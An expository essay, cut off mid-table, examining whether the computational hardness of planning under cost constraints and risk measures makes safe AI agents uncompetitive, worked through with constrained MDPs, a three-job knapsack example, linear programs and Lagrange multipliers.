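# Whether planning hardness makes risk-averse and constrained AI agents uncompetitive

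## The argument and the terms it uses

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing a course of actions whose combined result is good, such as a delivery robot's route or a software agent's series of edits and tests. To make such an agent safe, designers often limit, for instance, how much expense, damage or danger it may cause, or have it weigh bad outcomes more heavily than good ones. Computer scientists have proved that several of these additions make planning computationally harder than maximizing reward in the same environment. Some readers infer from these theorems that safe agents will need more computation than unsafe ones and will therefore lose to them.

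Spelled out, the inference has five premises:

1. Designers make agents safe by imposing constraints on them, or by having them optimize a risk measure (a number that scores the whole distribution of outcomes and not only its average).
2. Planning under such constraints and risk measures is computationally harder than maximizing expected reward.
3. Somebody has to pay for the extra difficulty.
4. Rivals without the constraints face an easier problem and do not pay.
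5. Competition removes the agents that pay.

No published work seems to state all five together. The argument combines proofs about constrained planning, a debate among AI safety researchers about the "alignment tax", and work in machine ethics on whether a computer could carry out a moral theory at all. The closest statement is a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*. The post describes a standard objection to compute-heavy safety measures: a lab that pays a large tax "gets undercut by one that doesn't". This objection covers the payment and the competition but not the theorems, because the measures it concerns, such as extra safeguards while a model runs, have little to do with planning under a budget. The post also rejects the objection, arguing that a developer can reserve the expensive treatment for the few actions that could end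 in catastrophe. If one action in a thousand costs a hundred times as much, the total cost rises by only about 10%.

### What the premises rest on

The idea that safety means constraints has decent support in the technical literature. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers commonly model safety at the planning stage as constrained decision making and use risk measures to target catastrophic outcomes in particular. But it also lists practices of a different kind: written rules that a language model uses to criticize and revise its output, checks on intermediate goals, and caps on the number of tool calls. The theorems about constrained planning do not describe a language model that checks its plan against a list of rules. So the premise holds for part of current practice, and the hardness results apply only to that part.

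The premises about payment and competition come from the idea of an alignment tax. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 speech by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having one that is competent. He defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", which includes worse performance as well as money. The entry *Alignment Tax* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, says the tax can range from "no tax", where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to "max tax", where aligning a system destroys all of its performance.

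According to a summary posted under *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's post about his speech, the speech mostly concerned systems that learn, as opposed to systems that plan or deduce, and it applied the tax to alignment, not competence. Anyone who bases the tax on theorems about planning is therefore making a new claim and needs to defend it separately.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave language models of different sizes a prompt of fourteen sample conversations, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate, and compared how well the models programmed with and without it. The small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, the prompt slightly lowered performance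 at every size. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive interventions might still impose a tax, and a prompt is among the lightest interventions. Their result does show that the tax can be negative, so its sign has to be measured.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it gives people an incentive to use models that are more capable but unaligned. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that companies in a highly competitive market cannot sustain a significant tax unless someone enforces common standards. He thought even 10% might be prohibitive, because customers switch models so easily. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, extends the idea from companies to AI systems themselves, and expects a kind of natural selection among them.

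The remaining claim, that unsafe rivals have the easier problem, resembles earlier work in machine ethics. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, compared how long a computer would need to judge actions by different ethical theories. Reynolds found hedonism computationally less complex than consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, and deontology, which judges it by duties and rules. The latter two fell into equivalent classes.

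*On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) is much broader in scope. It collects known results on the problems that consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics set for a decision maker. Most of these problems are intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them exactly grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Stenseke concludes that, under standard assumptions about computation, "perfect moral machines are impossible", and that in many cases even good approximations are infeasible. Stenseke also proposes a moral tractability thesis, which holds that computational limits constrain moral thinking in both people and machines, so a theory meant to guide action should not require calculations that its followers cannot perform.

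This supports the argument to a degree, but most of the sources of difficulty in Stenseke's survey are not moral. Finding the best plan among n optional actions by exhaustive search takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps. Exact inference from uncertain evidence is also hard, as are planning when the agent sees only part of its surroundings and finding an equilibrium among several agents with their own aims. A trading program designed only to maximize profit faces all of these problems. Stenseke establishes that moral machines face hard problems, but the argument requires them to face *harder* problems than their rivals do. Stenseke also cautions that the results may have limited relevance for many real systems, and that a complexity analysis of a self-driving car's moral competence offers little insight unless it starts from what that particular car can do. Many hard problems become manageable when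 some part of the input stays small.

Other papers draw pessimistic conclusions about safety from complexity theory but barely discuss planning. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, proves that verifying the safety of a sufficiently expressive system is coNP-complete, which means roughly that confirming it never fails is as hard as confirming that a complicated logical formula has no solution. Yao concludes that developers must limit what their systems can do, accept risks that they cannot verify, or find approaches that don't need verification. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly concludes that safety is undecidable for agents in general, meaning that no algorithm settles every case, and intractable once the agent's resources are finite. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how the work needed for people and AI agents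 to reach agreement grows with the number of agents and objectives.

Checking an arbitrary finished system is a different task from planning, though. A planner that solves a constrained problem produces a policy that satisfies the constraint by construction, at least within the model it was given, so nobody has to verify that policy from scratch. One could argue that verification puts careful developers at a competitive disadvantage, since only they would do it, but that argument would need evidence other than the theorems about planning.

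### Markov decision processes and backward induction

Those theorems concern a model called the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP runs for H steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step the agent is in one of S states and takes one of A actions. Taking action a in state s earns it a reward r(s, a), and it then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). That probability depends only on the current state and action.

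A policy is a rule that picks the next action. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a randomized policy may choose among actions at random. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. In the planning problem, the agent is given all the rewards and probabilities at the start and only has to calculate which policy has the highest value.

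Trying every policy is hopeless. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, there are 10 to the power of 100,000 deterministic rules that assign an action to each state at each step. Backward induction avoids the search by starting at the end. After the last step nothing remains to earn, so the value of every state is zero. For each earlier step h, the algorithm computes the best value obtainable from each state out of the values it has already computed for the step after:

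V_h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′) ]

The algorithm records the action that attains the maximum and moves back one step. When it reaches the first step, the recorded actions form an optimal policy. At each of H steps, it considers A actions in each of S states and sums over up to S next states for each action, so the running time is on the order of H·S²·A. In the example just given, that is about a billion elementary operations, which an ordinary laptop completes in seconds. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) states this bound for finding the lowest-cost policy, and it also applies to finding the highest-reward policy because reward can be treated as negative cost.

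The method works because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there or on what it would have done if chance had taken it elsewhere.

### Constraints and risk measures

In a constrained MDP, each action has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the agent has a budget B. The task is to find the policy with the highest value among those whose accumulated cost stays within the budget. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compares several definitions of staying within the budget. Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs at successive steps.

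| Kind of limit | Formal condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost constraint | E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ B | The average over many runs stays within the budget |
| Chance constraint | P[c₁ + … + c_H > B] ≤ δ | At most a share δ of runs exceeds the budget |
| Almost-sure constraint | P[c₁ + … + c_H ≤ B] = 1 | Every possible run ends within the budget |
| Anytime constraint | P[c₁ + … + c_t ≤ B] = 1 for every step t | Every possible run is within the budget at every step |

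These promises differ greatly in strength. An agent that spends nothing in nine runs and 500 in the tenth meets an expected-cost budget of 50. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes, in its discussion of robots and other embodied systems, that a budget on average cost does not guarantee safety on any single run. The almost-sure and anytime limits differ when costs can be negative, as with a car that burns fuel and can also refuel. A plan that requires the tank to fall below empty halfway and fill up again later satisfies a limit that applies only at the end of the trip, but no actual car can follow it.

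Designers who prefer a risk measure to a budget often choose conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst x% of cases, where the designer chooses x. Suppose a plan has 100 equally likely results, and the five worst are losses of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Its CVaR at 5% is a loss of 30, no matter how good the other 95 results are.

Budgets complicate backward induction because they make the choice at each step depend on earlier ones. Whether an action at step 40 would exceed the budget depends on how much the agent used in the first 39 steps. Under an expected-cost limit, it also depends on how much the policy would use in possible futures that may never occur, since the average includes all of them. McMahan describes this as a cyclic dependency among subproblems, which a single backward pass cannot resolve.

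Some safety rules do not have this effect. A flat ban on certain actions in certain states leaves backward induction with fewer options to compare. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) tested agents that must avoid colliding with one another. Its "safe-agents" follow a simple rule and exclude every action that might be unsafe. They replanned faster than all the other planners and performed well against malicious opponents. On large problems, where a limited computing budget kept tree search from looking far ahead, the more elaborate planners could not significantly outperform them. The safe-agents use rules of thumb, not optimal policies, so the finding does not contradict any theorem, but it does show that safety does not always make planning harder. The premise concerns limits on running totals and certain risk measures.

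### What "hard" means

Stenseke explains computational hardness with the example of a salad bar. Ingredients that taste good separately may taste awful together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to try every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, and tasting one per second would take about 34 years. A taster a billion times faster could try every combination of fifty ingredients in thirteen days, but ten more ingredients would multiply that time by about a thousand.

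Problems like this are called NP-hard. NP is the family of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time bounded by a polynomial in the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. H·S²·A, by contrast, is a polynomial, so unconstrained planning in a small explicit model counts as easy. Even one of the limits in the table makes the problem NP-hard for deterministic policies, according to McMahan's summary of the literature. With two limits, just finding a deterministic policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. If the agent can randomize, the problem is no longer NP-hard for expected-cost constraints, but it remains so for the others.

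NP-hardness concerns exact solutions in the worst case. An NP-hard problem may still have algorithms that quickly solve most of the cases that arise in practice, or that quickly come close to the best value. The strongest kind of fast approximation algorithm is the fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, or FPTAS. The user chooses an error ε, as small as they like, and the algorithm comes within ε of the best value in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and 1/ε. If the running time grows with the square of 1/ε, for example, halving the error quadruples it. If the time did not have to be polynomial in 1/ε, an algorithm might need 2 to the power of 1/ε steps, and high accuracy would take too long even on small problems.

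### Three ways to pay

"Somebody has to pay for the extra difficulty" runs together three quite different costs.

A *computational tax* is the additional computation needed to find a good safe policy. This computation may take extra money or time. In a workshop paper on the running time of ethical algorithms, Stenseke and Balkenius (2022) point out that a slow decision can be as bad as a wrong one when a self-driving car is about to collide or a robotic surgeon's patient is in critical condition.

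*Lost reward* is how much less the best safe policy earns than the best unrestricted one. A courier who keeps to the speed limit delivers fewer parcels than one who speeds, even if finding the best legal route takes no time or effort.

A *weaker guarantee* is a safety promise that designers have relaxed to make planning easier, for instance by requiring it to hold on average rather than in every run. The relaxed promise may no longer mean much. For example, after finding strict safety intractable, *Pandora's Toolbox* considers a definition that counts an agent as safe enough if no more than a small fraction ε of its requests are dangerous. It observes that one can easily build a machine that is always dangerous but still counts as almost perfectly safe under this definition.

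Only the computational tax has anything to do with hardness. Let U be the value of the best unrestricted policy, C the value of the best safe policy, and F the value of the safe policy that the planner actually finds. The safe agent's shortfall is then

U − F = (U − C) + (C − F).

The first bracket, U − C, is the reward lost to the constraint. It depends on what the constraint forbids, and unlimited computing power would not reduce it. The second bracket, C − F, is the part that more computation or a better algorithm can close. If U is 100, C is 90 and F is 88, a planner with unlimited computing power recovers 2 of the 12 missing points. A weaker guarantee permits more policies, so it tends to raise C, and it may also make C easier to reach. Anyone who blames NP-hardness for safe agents' lower reward has to show that the second bracket is the larger one.

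Defenders of the argument need a figure for how much more computation a safe agent must use to do as well as an unsafe one. Leike's post proposes a measure. If aligning a model lowers its performance on some task from Z to Z′, and the model needs T% more computation at the time of use to get back to Z, then the alignment tax is T%. The tax is 100% for a model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one. Leike puts it at 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but a comment under *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* rightly objects that three extra answers on a tenth of the tasks make 30%. Leike also counts the cost of developing the aligned model and the delay before its release as taxes. For GPT-3, the alignment work took about nine months, and reusing data and code later reduced this to three. Neither of these other taxes has an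 obvious connection to the complexity of planning.

The complexity class of constrained planning does not determine how much extra computation a constrained agent needs in practice. An instance of an NP-hard problem with three yes-or-no choices has only eight combinations to check. Unconstrained planning takes polynomial time, yet with a billion states, 10 actions and 100 steps, backward induction needs about 10²¹ operations, or some 30,000 years at a billion operations a second. At that scale both agents have to approximate, and which one has the advantage depends on how much computation the constraint adds to finding a good approximation. The theorems alone are consistent with an increase of a few percent or a factor of a thousand.

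### An example with three jobs

A very small example is enough to distinguish the different costs. An agent receives three job offers, one after another, and may accept or skip each. Every accepted job uses part of a budget of 50 units, which might stand for hours on a hazardous machine or anything else a designer wants to cap.

| Job | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 10 |
| Second | 100 | 20 |
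| Third | 120 | 30 |

As an MDP, this problem is deterministic and has three steps, with one state and two actions at each step. Without the budget, backward induction is trivial because every job adds reward. The agent accepts all three and earns 280, but the total cost is 60, which is 10 over the budget. Once the budget applies, the agent cannot decide whether to accept the third job without knowing which of the first two it accepted.

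The computational tax is the effort of working out which jobs to take. The lost reward is the gap between 280 and the best total that fits the budget, and better planning cannot reduce it. The designer could weaken the guarantee by requiring only that the cost average 50 over many rounds, so that the agent may sometimes take all three jobs and spend 60. This changes nothing if the agent's policy is deterministic, because every round then has the same cost, which is also the average. The weaker guarantee makes a difference only when the agent may choose at random.

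## Why hard limits make planning hard

With three jobs on offer, the agent has only eight possible plans, few enough to list.

| Jobs accepted | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First | 60 | 10 |
| Second | 100 | 20 |
| Third | 120 | 30 |
| First and second | 160 | 30 |
| First and third | 180 | 40 |
| Second and third | 220 | 50 |
| All three | 280 | 60 |

The best plan that costs at most 50 is to skip the first job and accept the other two, for a reward of 220. A deterministic agent therefore earns 60 less than the 280 it could have earned without the budget.

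Choosing the jobs that pay most per unit of cost can miss the best plan. The first job pays 6 per unit, the second 5 and the third 4. An agent that follows this rule accepts the first two jobs, cannot cover the third with the remaining 20 units, and finishes with 160. The best plan leaves out the first job, which has the highest rate of pay, and the agent learns this only by comparing combinations. Each extra job doubles the number of combinations, so n jobs allow 2ⁿ plans.

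### The knapsack problem

Mathematicians call this puzzle the knapsack problem. Each item has a value and a weight, and the task is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a bag's weight limit. This problem is NP-hard. To prove that constrained planning is also NP-hard, it is enough to show that any knapsack problem can be quickly rewritten as a constrained planning problem, because a fast planner could then solve knapsack problems quickly too.

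*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) gives a short version of this proof. It uses a chain with one state per item. In state j, the agent either chooses item j or skips it, then moves to state j + 1. Choosing the item gives a reward equal to its value and a cost equal to its weight, and skipping it gives neither. The model multiplies rewards and costs at step j by γʲ⁻¹, for some γ between 0 and 1, so the proof divides item j's value and weight by the same factor to cancel the discount. A deterministic policy in this chain is a list of yes-or-no choices, one per item. Its reward is proportional to the total value of the chosen items, and its cost is proportional to their total weight.

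The limit in their proof is a chance constraint, but nothing in the chain is random, so a deterministic policy exceeds the budget either always or never. The constraint therefore permits exactly the loads that fit in the bag.

McMahan and Zhu (2023) show in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that planning under one anytime constraint is NP-hard even in an environment with a single state, two actions, and rewards and costs that are fixed whole numbers at each step. Without the constraint, the planner only has to compare two numbers at each step. This is the strongest evidence for the premise that constraints make planning harder, because the budget is the only difference between the two planning problems.

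### Why one backward pass is not enough

With a budget of 50, the agent should accept the third job if it has spent 20 or less, but must reject it if it has spent 30. The agent therefore cannot choose correctly using a rule based only on the current state.

McMahan and Zhu show how much an agent can lose by forgetting how much of its budget it has used. Suppose the first step uses either none or all of the budget, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step the agent may collect a reward x, which also uses the entire budget. An agent that remembers what the first step used collects x in half of all runs, for an average of x/2. An agent that doesn't remember must never collect, because the budget might already be gone, so it earns zero however large x is.

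Remembering past costs helps an agent even when its only goal is to stay within budget. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives an example with a budget of 5 and a first step that costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between an action that always costs 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. If the first step cost 1, the fixed-cost action keeps the total to 4. If it cost 3, that action would bring the total to 6, so the agent should gamble, which succeeds half the time. An agent that adapts in this way stays within budget in three quarters of runs, compared with half for one that always takes the same action.

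Under an expected-cost constraint, an agent can't choose the right action from its past spending alone, because that action can also depend on places it will never visit. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two sites, each offering a job that costs 60. The job at site A pays 100, the job at site B pays 120, and the agent's average cost may not exceed 30. A deterministic agent can accept the job at only one site without exceeding this limit, so it should accept at B and refuse at A. If B's pay fell to 80, it should do the reverse. The right action at A therefore depends on the pay at B, even though an agent sent to A never visits B. With many sites that differ in probability and cost, choosing where to accept is again a knapsack problem.

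McMahan restores a step-by-step method by giving each possible next state its own allowance. The cost of the current action plus the probability-weighted average of these allowances must not exceed the agent's current allowance. Dividing the allowance correctly for a single step is NP-hard, even when each next state can receive only one of two amounts.

### One limit, two limits

Computer scientists have known since about 2000 that a single expected-cost limit makes finding the best deterministic policy NP-hard. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that the yes-or-no version of the problem is NP-hard for both finite and infinite horizons.

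Finding a policy that stays within a single limit is usually much easier than finding the best such policy. The planner ignores reward, uses backward induction to find the lowest-cost policy, and checks whether it fits the budget. This works for a single expected-cost, almost-sure or anytime limit. But according to McMahan, finding even one acceptable policy is hard under a chance constraint.

A second limit removes this fallback. Suppose the three jobs, which cause 10, 20 and 30 units of wear, are now compulsory, and the agent has to assign each to one of two machines. Each machine may take on at most 30 units. The only solution is to put the third job on one machine and the first two on the other. If the jobs caused 10, 20 and 40 units of wear and each machine could take 35, no assignment would work. When each limit is half the total wear, the agent has to divide a list of numbers into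 two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, another NP-hard problem, and McMahan and Zhu use it to prove that finding any policy that stays within two anytime limits is NP-hard.

The proof also shows that accepting less reward does not make the worst cases tractable as long as both budgets remain strict. If the agent earns a reward only for finishing, a planner that guarantees even a tiny fraction of the best reward must still find a valid assignment.

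In these hard cases, though, the two budgets add up to exactly the total amount of work, and the agent is not allowed to refuse a job. Many real agents can stop, wait or hand a task back to a person. If doing nothing is always possible and uses none of any budget, it satisfies every cap, however many there are. Finding a safe policy is then trivial, although finding the best one is still NP-hard.

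| Kind of limit | Best deterministic policy | Any acceptable deterministic policy | Best policy if the agent may randomize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | NP-hard | Easy with one limit, NP-hard with two | Polynomial time |
| Chance | NP-hard | NP-hard with one limit | NP-hard |
| Almost-sure | NP-hard | Easy with one limit, NP-hard with two | NP-hard |
| Anytime | NP-hard | Easy with one limit, NP-hard with two | NP-hard |

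### Why drawing lots does not always help

An agent that may randomize can choose among the eight job plans by lottery. If every run must cost at most 50, the lottery can include only plans that cost at most 50. Each of these plans earns at most 220, so the lottery earns at most 220 on average. Randomizing therefore gains nothing, and finding the best lottery still requires solving the knapsack problem.

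McMahan and Zhu prove in general that, under anytime constraints, any randomized policy can be replaced by a deterministic one with at least as much expected reward. Wherever the original would choose at random, the deterministic policy always takes whichever of the possible actions has the highest expected reward from then on. It never uses more of the budget than the original could have, because it does only things that the original might have done.

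Under a chance constraint, choosing between plans at random can raise the average reward. If one run in ten may exceed the budget, the agent can accept all three jobs in a tenth of runs and earn 220 in the rest, which averages 0.1 × 280 + 0.9 × 220 = 226. To reach 226, the planner must still find the plan worth 220. Since 220 can be calculated from 226, a fast method for finding the best random mix would also solve the knapsack problem quickly. Randomization makes planning easy only for limits on expected cost, because a linear program can then find the best policy.

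Planning under chance constraints is probably even harder than the knapsack problem. Haase and Kiefer prove that, for processes that never return to an earlier state, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy can keep the total cost within a budget with at least a given probability. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most researchers think it is strictly larger. The additional difficulty arises because the agent's choices alternate with random outcomes. A full plan must cover every sequence of outcomes, so writing it down can take exponential space. For their proof, Haase and Kiefer start from a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to add numbers to a sum, one aiming for an exact total and the other trying to prevent it. They then replace the second player with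 coin tosses.

Checking whether a plan meets a budget limit can be hard even when the agent has no choices left to make. If the plan is fixed and its steps have random costs, deciding whether the chance of staying within the budget exceeds a given level is NP-hard.

### If P equals NP

NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP. On November 28, *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) described that question as unsolved, and *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about unpublished AI results. A practical algorithm for NP-hard problems would make the knapsack version of constrained planning easy and remove much of the support for the argument against safe agents.

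Some of the hardness would remain even if P equaled NP. Haase and Kiefer also ask whether an agent can guarantee, with probability 1, a total reward of at least U at a total cost of at most C. When the process may return to earlier states, this problem is EXP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Computer scientists have proved that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Haase and Kiefer leave open whether the problem is this hard with a single budget and no reward guarantee.

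### A table indexed by cost

Even so, the planner can solve the three-job problem quickly by treating the remaining budget as part of the state and running backward induction as before. Each entry below is the most the agent can still earn, given the current job and the remaining budget.

| Budget left | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the third job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
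| At the second job | 0 | 0 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 220 |
| At the first job | 0 | 60 | 100 | 160 | 180 | 220 |

The planner fills in each entry by comparing skipping the job with accepting it. At the second job with 50 left, skipping yields 120. Accepting earns 100 and leaves 30 for the third job, which earns another 120, so the entry is 220. At the first job with 50 left, accepting yields 60 + 120 = 180 and skipping yields 220, so the agent skips the first job and accepts the other two.

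For three jobs, filling in the table takes more work than listing all eight plans. For 100 jobs with whole-number costs and a budget of 50, the table has 5,100 entries, while there are about 1.3 × 10^30 plans.

McMahan and Zhu apply the same idea to any MDP with anytime constraints. If D is the largest number of different running totals the agent could have reached at any step, and each action has at most n possible costs, their planner needs on the order of H·S²·A·n·D operations, which is n·D times the work of unconstrained planning. With fixed whole-number costs and a budget of 50, D is at most 51, so the billion operations for an environment with 1,000 states become up to about 51 billion. On a laptop, planning would take a minute or so instead of seconds. But if the unconstrained problem already strained the available hardware, 51 times as much computation would be a very large burden.

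The table is consistent with the hardness theorems because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. A 30-digit budget adds only 30 characters to the input, but a table with a column for every smaller whole number would need up to 10³⁰ columns. Each additional digit multiplies the number of columns by ten. Haase and Kiefer call such a method pseudo-polynomial because its running time is polynomial in the value of the numbers but exponential in the number of digits.

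McMahan and Zhu note that real computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so their method technically runs in polynomial time on any real machine. This helps little in practice, because a 64-bit number can take about 18 quintillion values. In their own experiment, they gave a planner 15 jobs with random costs between 0 and 1. Random decimals almost never add up to the same total twice, so the planner had to track tens of thousands of totals, and the exact method took around a minute. The budget in this test was 15, which no combination of the jobs could exceed, so a planner that first solved the unconstrained problem and checked the cost would have finished almost immediately.

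Whether the table is practical therefore depends on how finely the designer measures cost. A cap of 20 risky actions or 50 machine hours needs few columns. The number of separate caps matters even more, because the table needs an entry for every combination of remaining budgets. Ten caps of 50 units each give 51¹⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁷. McMahan and Zhu think no exact algorithm is likely to avoid exponential growth in the number of caps, so the premise is strongest for agents with many of them.

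### Typical cases, near misses and memory

McMahan and Zhu suggest that worst-case analysis may be too pessimistic for anytime constraints. The best achievable reward can jump when a cost or budget changes slightly. In the example, lowering the budget from 50 to 49 rules out the plan worth 220 and leaves a best plan worth 180, so a 2% cut in the budget lowers the reward by 18%. Hard cases often rely on costs fitting the budget this exactly. McMahan and Zhu propose studying average cases, or inputs with small random disturbances, to learn how often the difficulty would arise in practice.

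Most of the theorems also apply only to finding the exact optimum. An agent that earned 219 instead of 220 would be almost as competitive, and approximation schemes can get that close in polynomial time for several kinds of limit, provided the agent has only one.

The difficulty can also depend on which policies the designer permits. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) examines a limit on expected future cost that must hold after every possible history. In one example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and then moves to a third, where it can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit allows no future cost from the first starting state and a cost of 1 from the second. An agent that remembers where it started can therefore take the reward half the time, while one that always behaves the same way in the third state must never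 take it.

Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best policy without such memory is NP-hard, even when small violations of the limits are allowed. But if the policy can use the full history and small violations are acceptable, their algorithm comes within any chosen error of the best reward in polynomial time. Instead of storing the history, the agent carries forward targets for future reward and cost, and updates both after each step.

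The theorems concern calculation in a known environment, but an agent that has to learn its environment also needs data. Lu and Yi find that a chance constraint need not make the agent need much more of it. Under their assumptions, the number of observations needed for a good reward grows with the number of states and actions, and with the desired accuracy, in the same way as for an unconstrained agent. Certifying safety adds a separate term, which grows as the safety margin shrinks. They assume that the learner already has a planner that can solve the constrained problem, so their result does not address the extra computation that the constraint requires.

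## What randomized policies and Lagrange multipliers make easy

For limits on expected cost, the hardness proofs apply only to deterministic policies. An agent that can randomize its actions can plan in polynomial time, even under many such limits. Defenders of constrained agents can therefore reply that the second premise, that constraints make planning harder, depends on requiring deterministic policies, which designers don't have to do.

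### A linear program over visit frequencies

Instead of searching through policies, the planner works out how often the agent should take each action in each state. Let x_h(s, a) be the probability that, at step h, the agent is in state s and takes action a. Together these probabilities form the policy's occupancy measure. Expected reward is a weighted sum of them, since each action's reward counts in proportion to how often the agent takes it. The same goes for expected cost. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, the planner has to

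maximize Σ_{h,s,a} x_h(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to

Σ_a x_1(s, a) = μ(s) for every state s,

Σ_a x_{h+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} x_h(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′ and every step h before the last,

Σ_{h,s,a} x_h(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ B,

and x_h(s, a) ≥ 0 throughout.

The two equations make the agent act in each state exactly as often as it arrives there, and the inequality enforces the budget. No term multiplies one unknown by another, so this is a linear program, which known algorithms can solve in time polynomial in the length of its description.

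For the environment with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, the linear program has a million unknowns and 100,000 equations, plus one constraint for each budget. With ten budgets of 50 units each, the table indexed by remaining budget needed about 10¹⁷ combinations, whereas the linear program needs only ten budget constraints. *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) sets out the version for processes that never end and discount later rewards. That version is smaller, with one unknown for each pair of state and action.

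To turn the solution into a policy, the planner divides x_h(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s at step h, which gives the probability of choosing a there. A theorem from Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained MDPs, restated by Zadorojniy and Shwartz, implies that with one limit, some optimal policy picks a fixed action in every state but one, where it randomizes between two. With K limits, some optimal policy needs at most K such extra actions, counted across all states.

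The program cannot express a limit on individual runs, because an occupancy measure doesn't record which actions occur in the same run. Suppose one agent tosses a single coin to decide whether to accept all three jobs or none, while another tosses a separate coin for each job. Both agents accept any given job half the time, so their occupancy measures are identical. But the first agent spends 60 in half of its runs, while the second does so in only an eighth.

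The method also requires all the totals to use the same discount rate. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg that even deciding whether the limits can all be met together is NP-hard when they use many different discount rates.

### A lottery over the three jobs

In the job example, the agent chooses the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ of accepting each job. It maximizes the average reward, 60p₁ + 100p₂ + 120p₃, while keeping the average cost, 10p₁ + 20p₂ + 30p₃, at or below 50. Choosing the jobs with the highest reward per unit of cost failed for the deterministic agent, but it works here because the agent can in effect accept a fraction of a job. It always accepts the first two jobs, which use 30 units, and accepts the third with probability 2/3, which uses the remaining 20. The average reward is 60 + 100 + 80 = 240.

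This is 20 more than the best deterministic plan earns. The agent gets the extra 20 by going over budget in two runs out of three, when it accepts all the jobs and spends 60. In the other run it spends 30. It never uses the plan worth 220, the best one that always stays within the budget of 50.

If the 50 units are hours of wear that accumulate over a year of daily rounds, the designer may care only about the average. But if the machine breaks at 55 units in a single round, it breaks in two rounds out of three. The planner avoids the hard computation by guaranteeing only that average use stays within the limit, not that every round does.

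A limit on the average cost does restrict bad runs to some extent. By Markov's inequality, if costs are never negative and average m, at most a share m/50 of runs can cost more than 50. A designer who wanted no more than 1% of runs above 50 could therefore cap the average at 0.5, which would replace a hard planning problem with an easy one. But the best policy under that cap accepts only the first job, and only one time in twenty, so it earns 3 on average, while the plan worth 220 never goes over 50.

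Random choice is also unwelcome in some settings, however well it performs. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions self-driving cars and websites that would show each customer something different. Designers can make the random choices reproducible by controlling the random-number generator, but they would still have to explain to an injured person why the car took the riskier option that time.

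### Putting a price on cost

Lagrangian relaxation reaches the same solution by a route that suits large problems better. It drops the budget and charges the agent a price λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost. The planner then maximizes

expected reward − λ · (expected cost − B).

For a fixed multiplier λ, the Lagrangian relaxation is an ordinary MDP with reward r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a), so backward induction solves it.

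In the job example, a job is worth accepting when the price is below its pay per unit of cost, which is 6, 5 and 4 for the three jobs. The last column below shows the largest value of the expression at each price.

| Price λ | Jobs worth accepting | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three | 280 |
| 3 | All three | 280 − 3 × (60 − 50) = 250 |
| 4 | First and second, with the third a tie | 160 − 4 × (30 − 50) = 240 |
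| 5 | First, with the second a tie | 60 − 5 × (10 − 50) = 260 |

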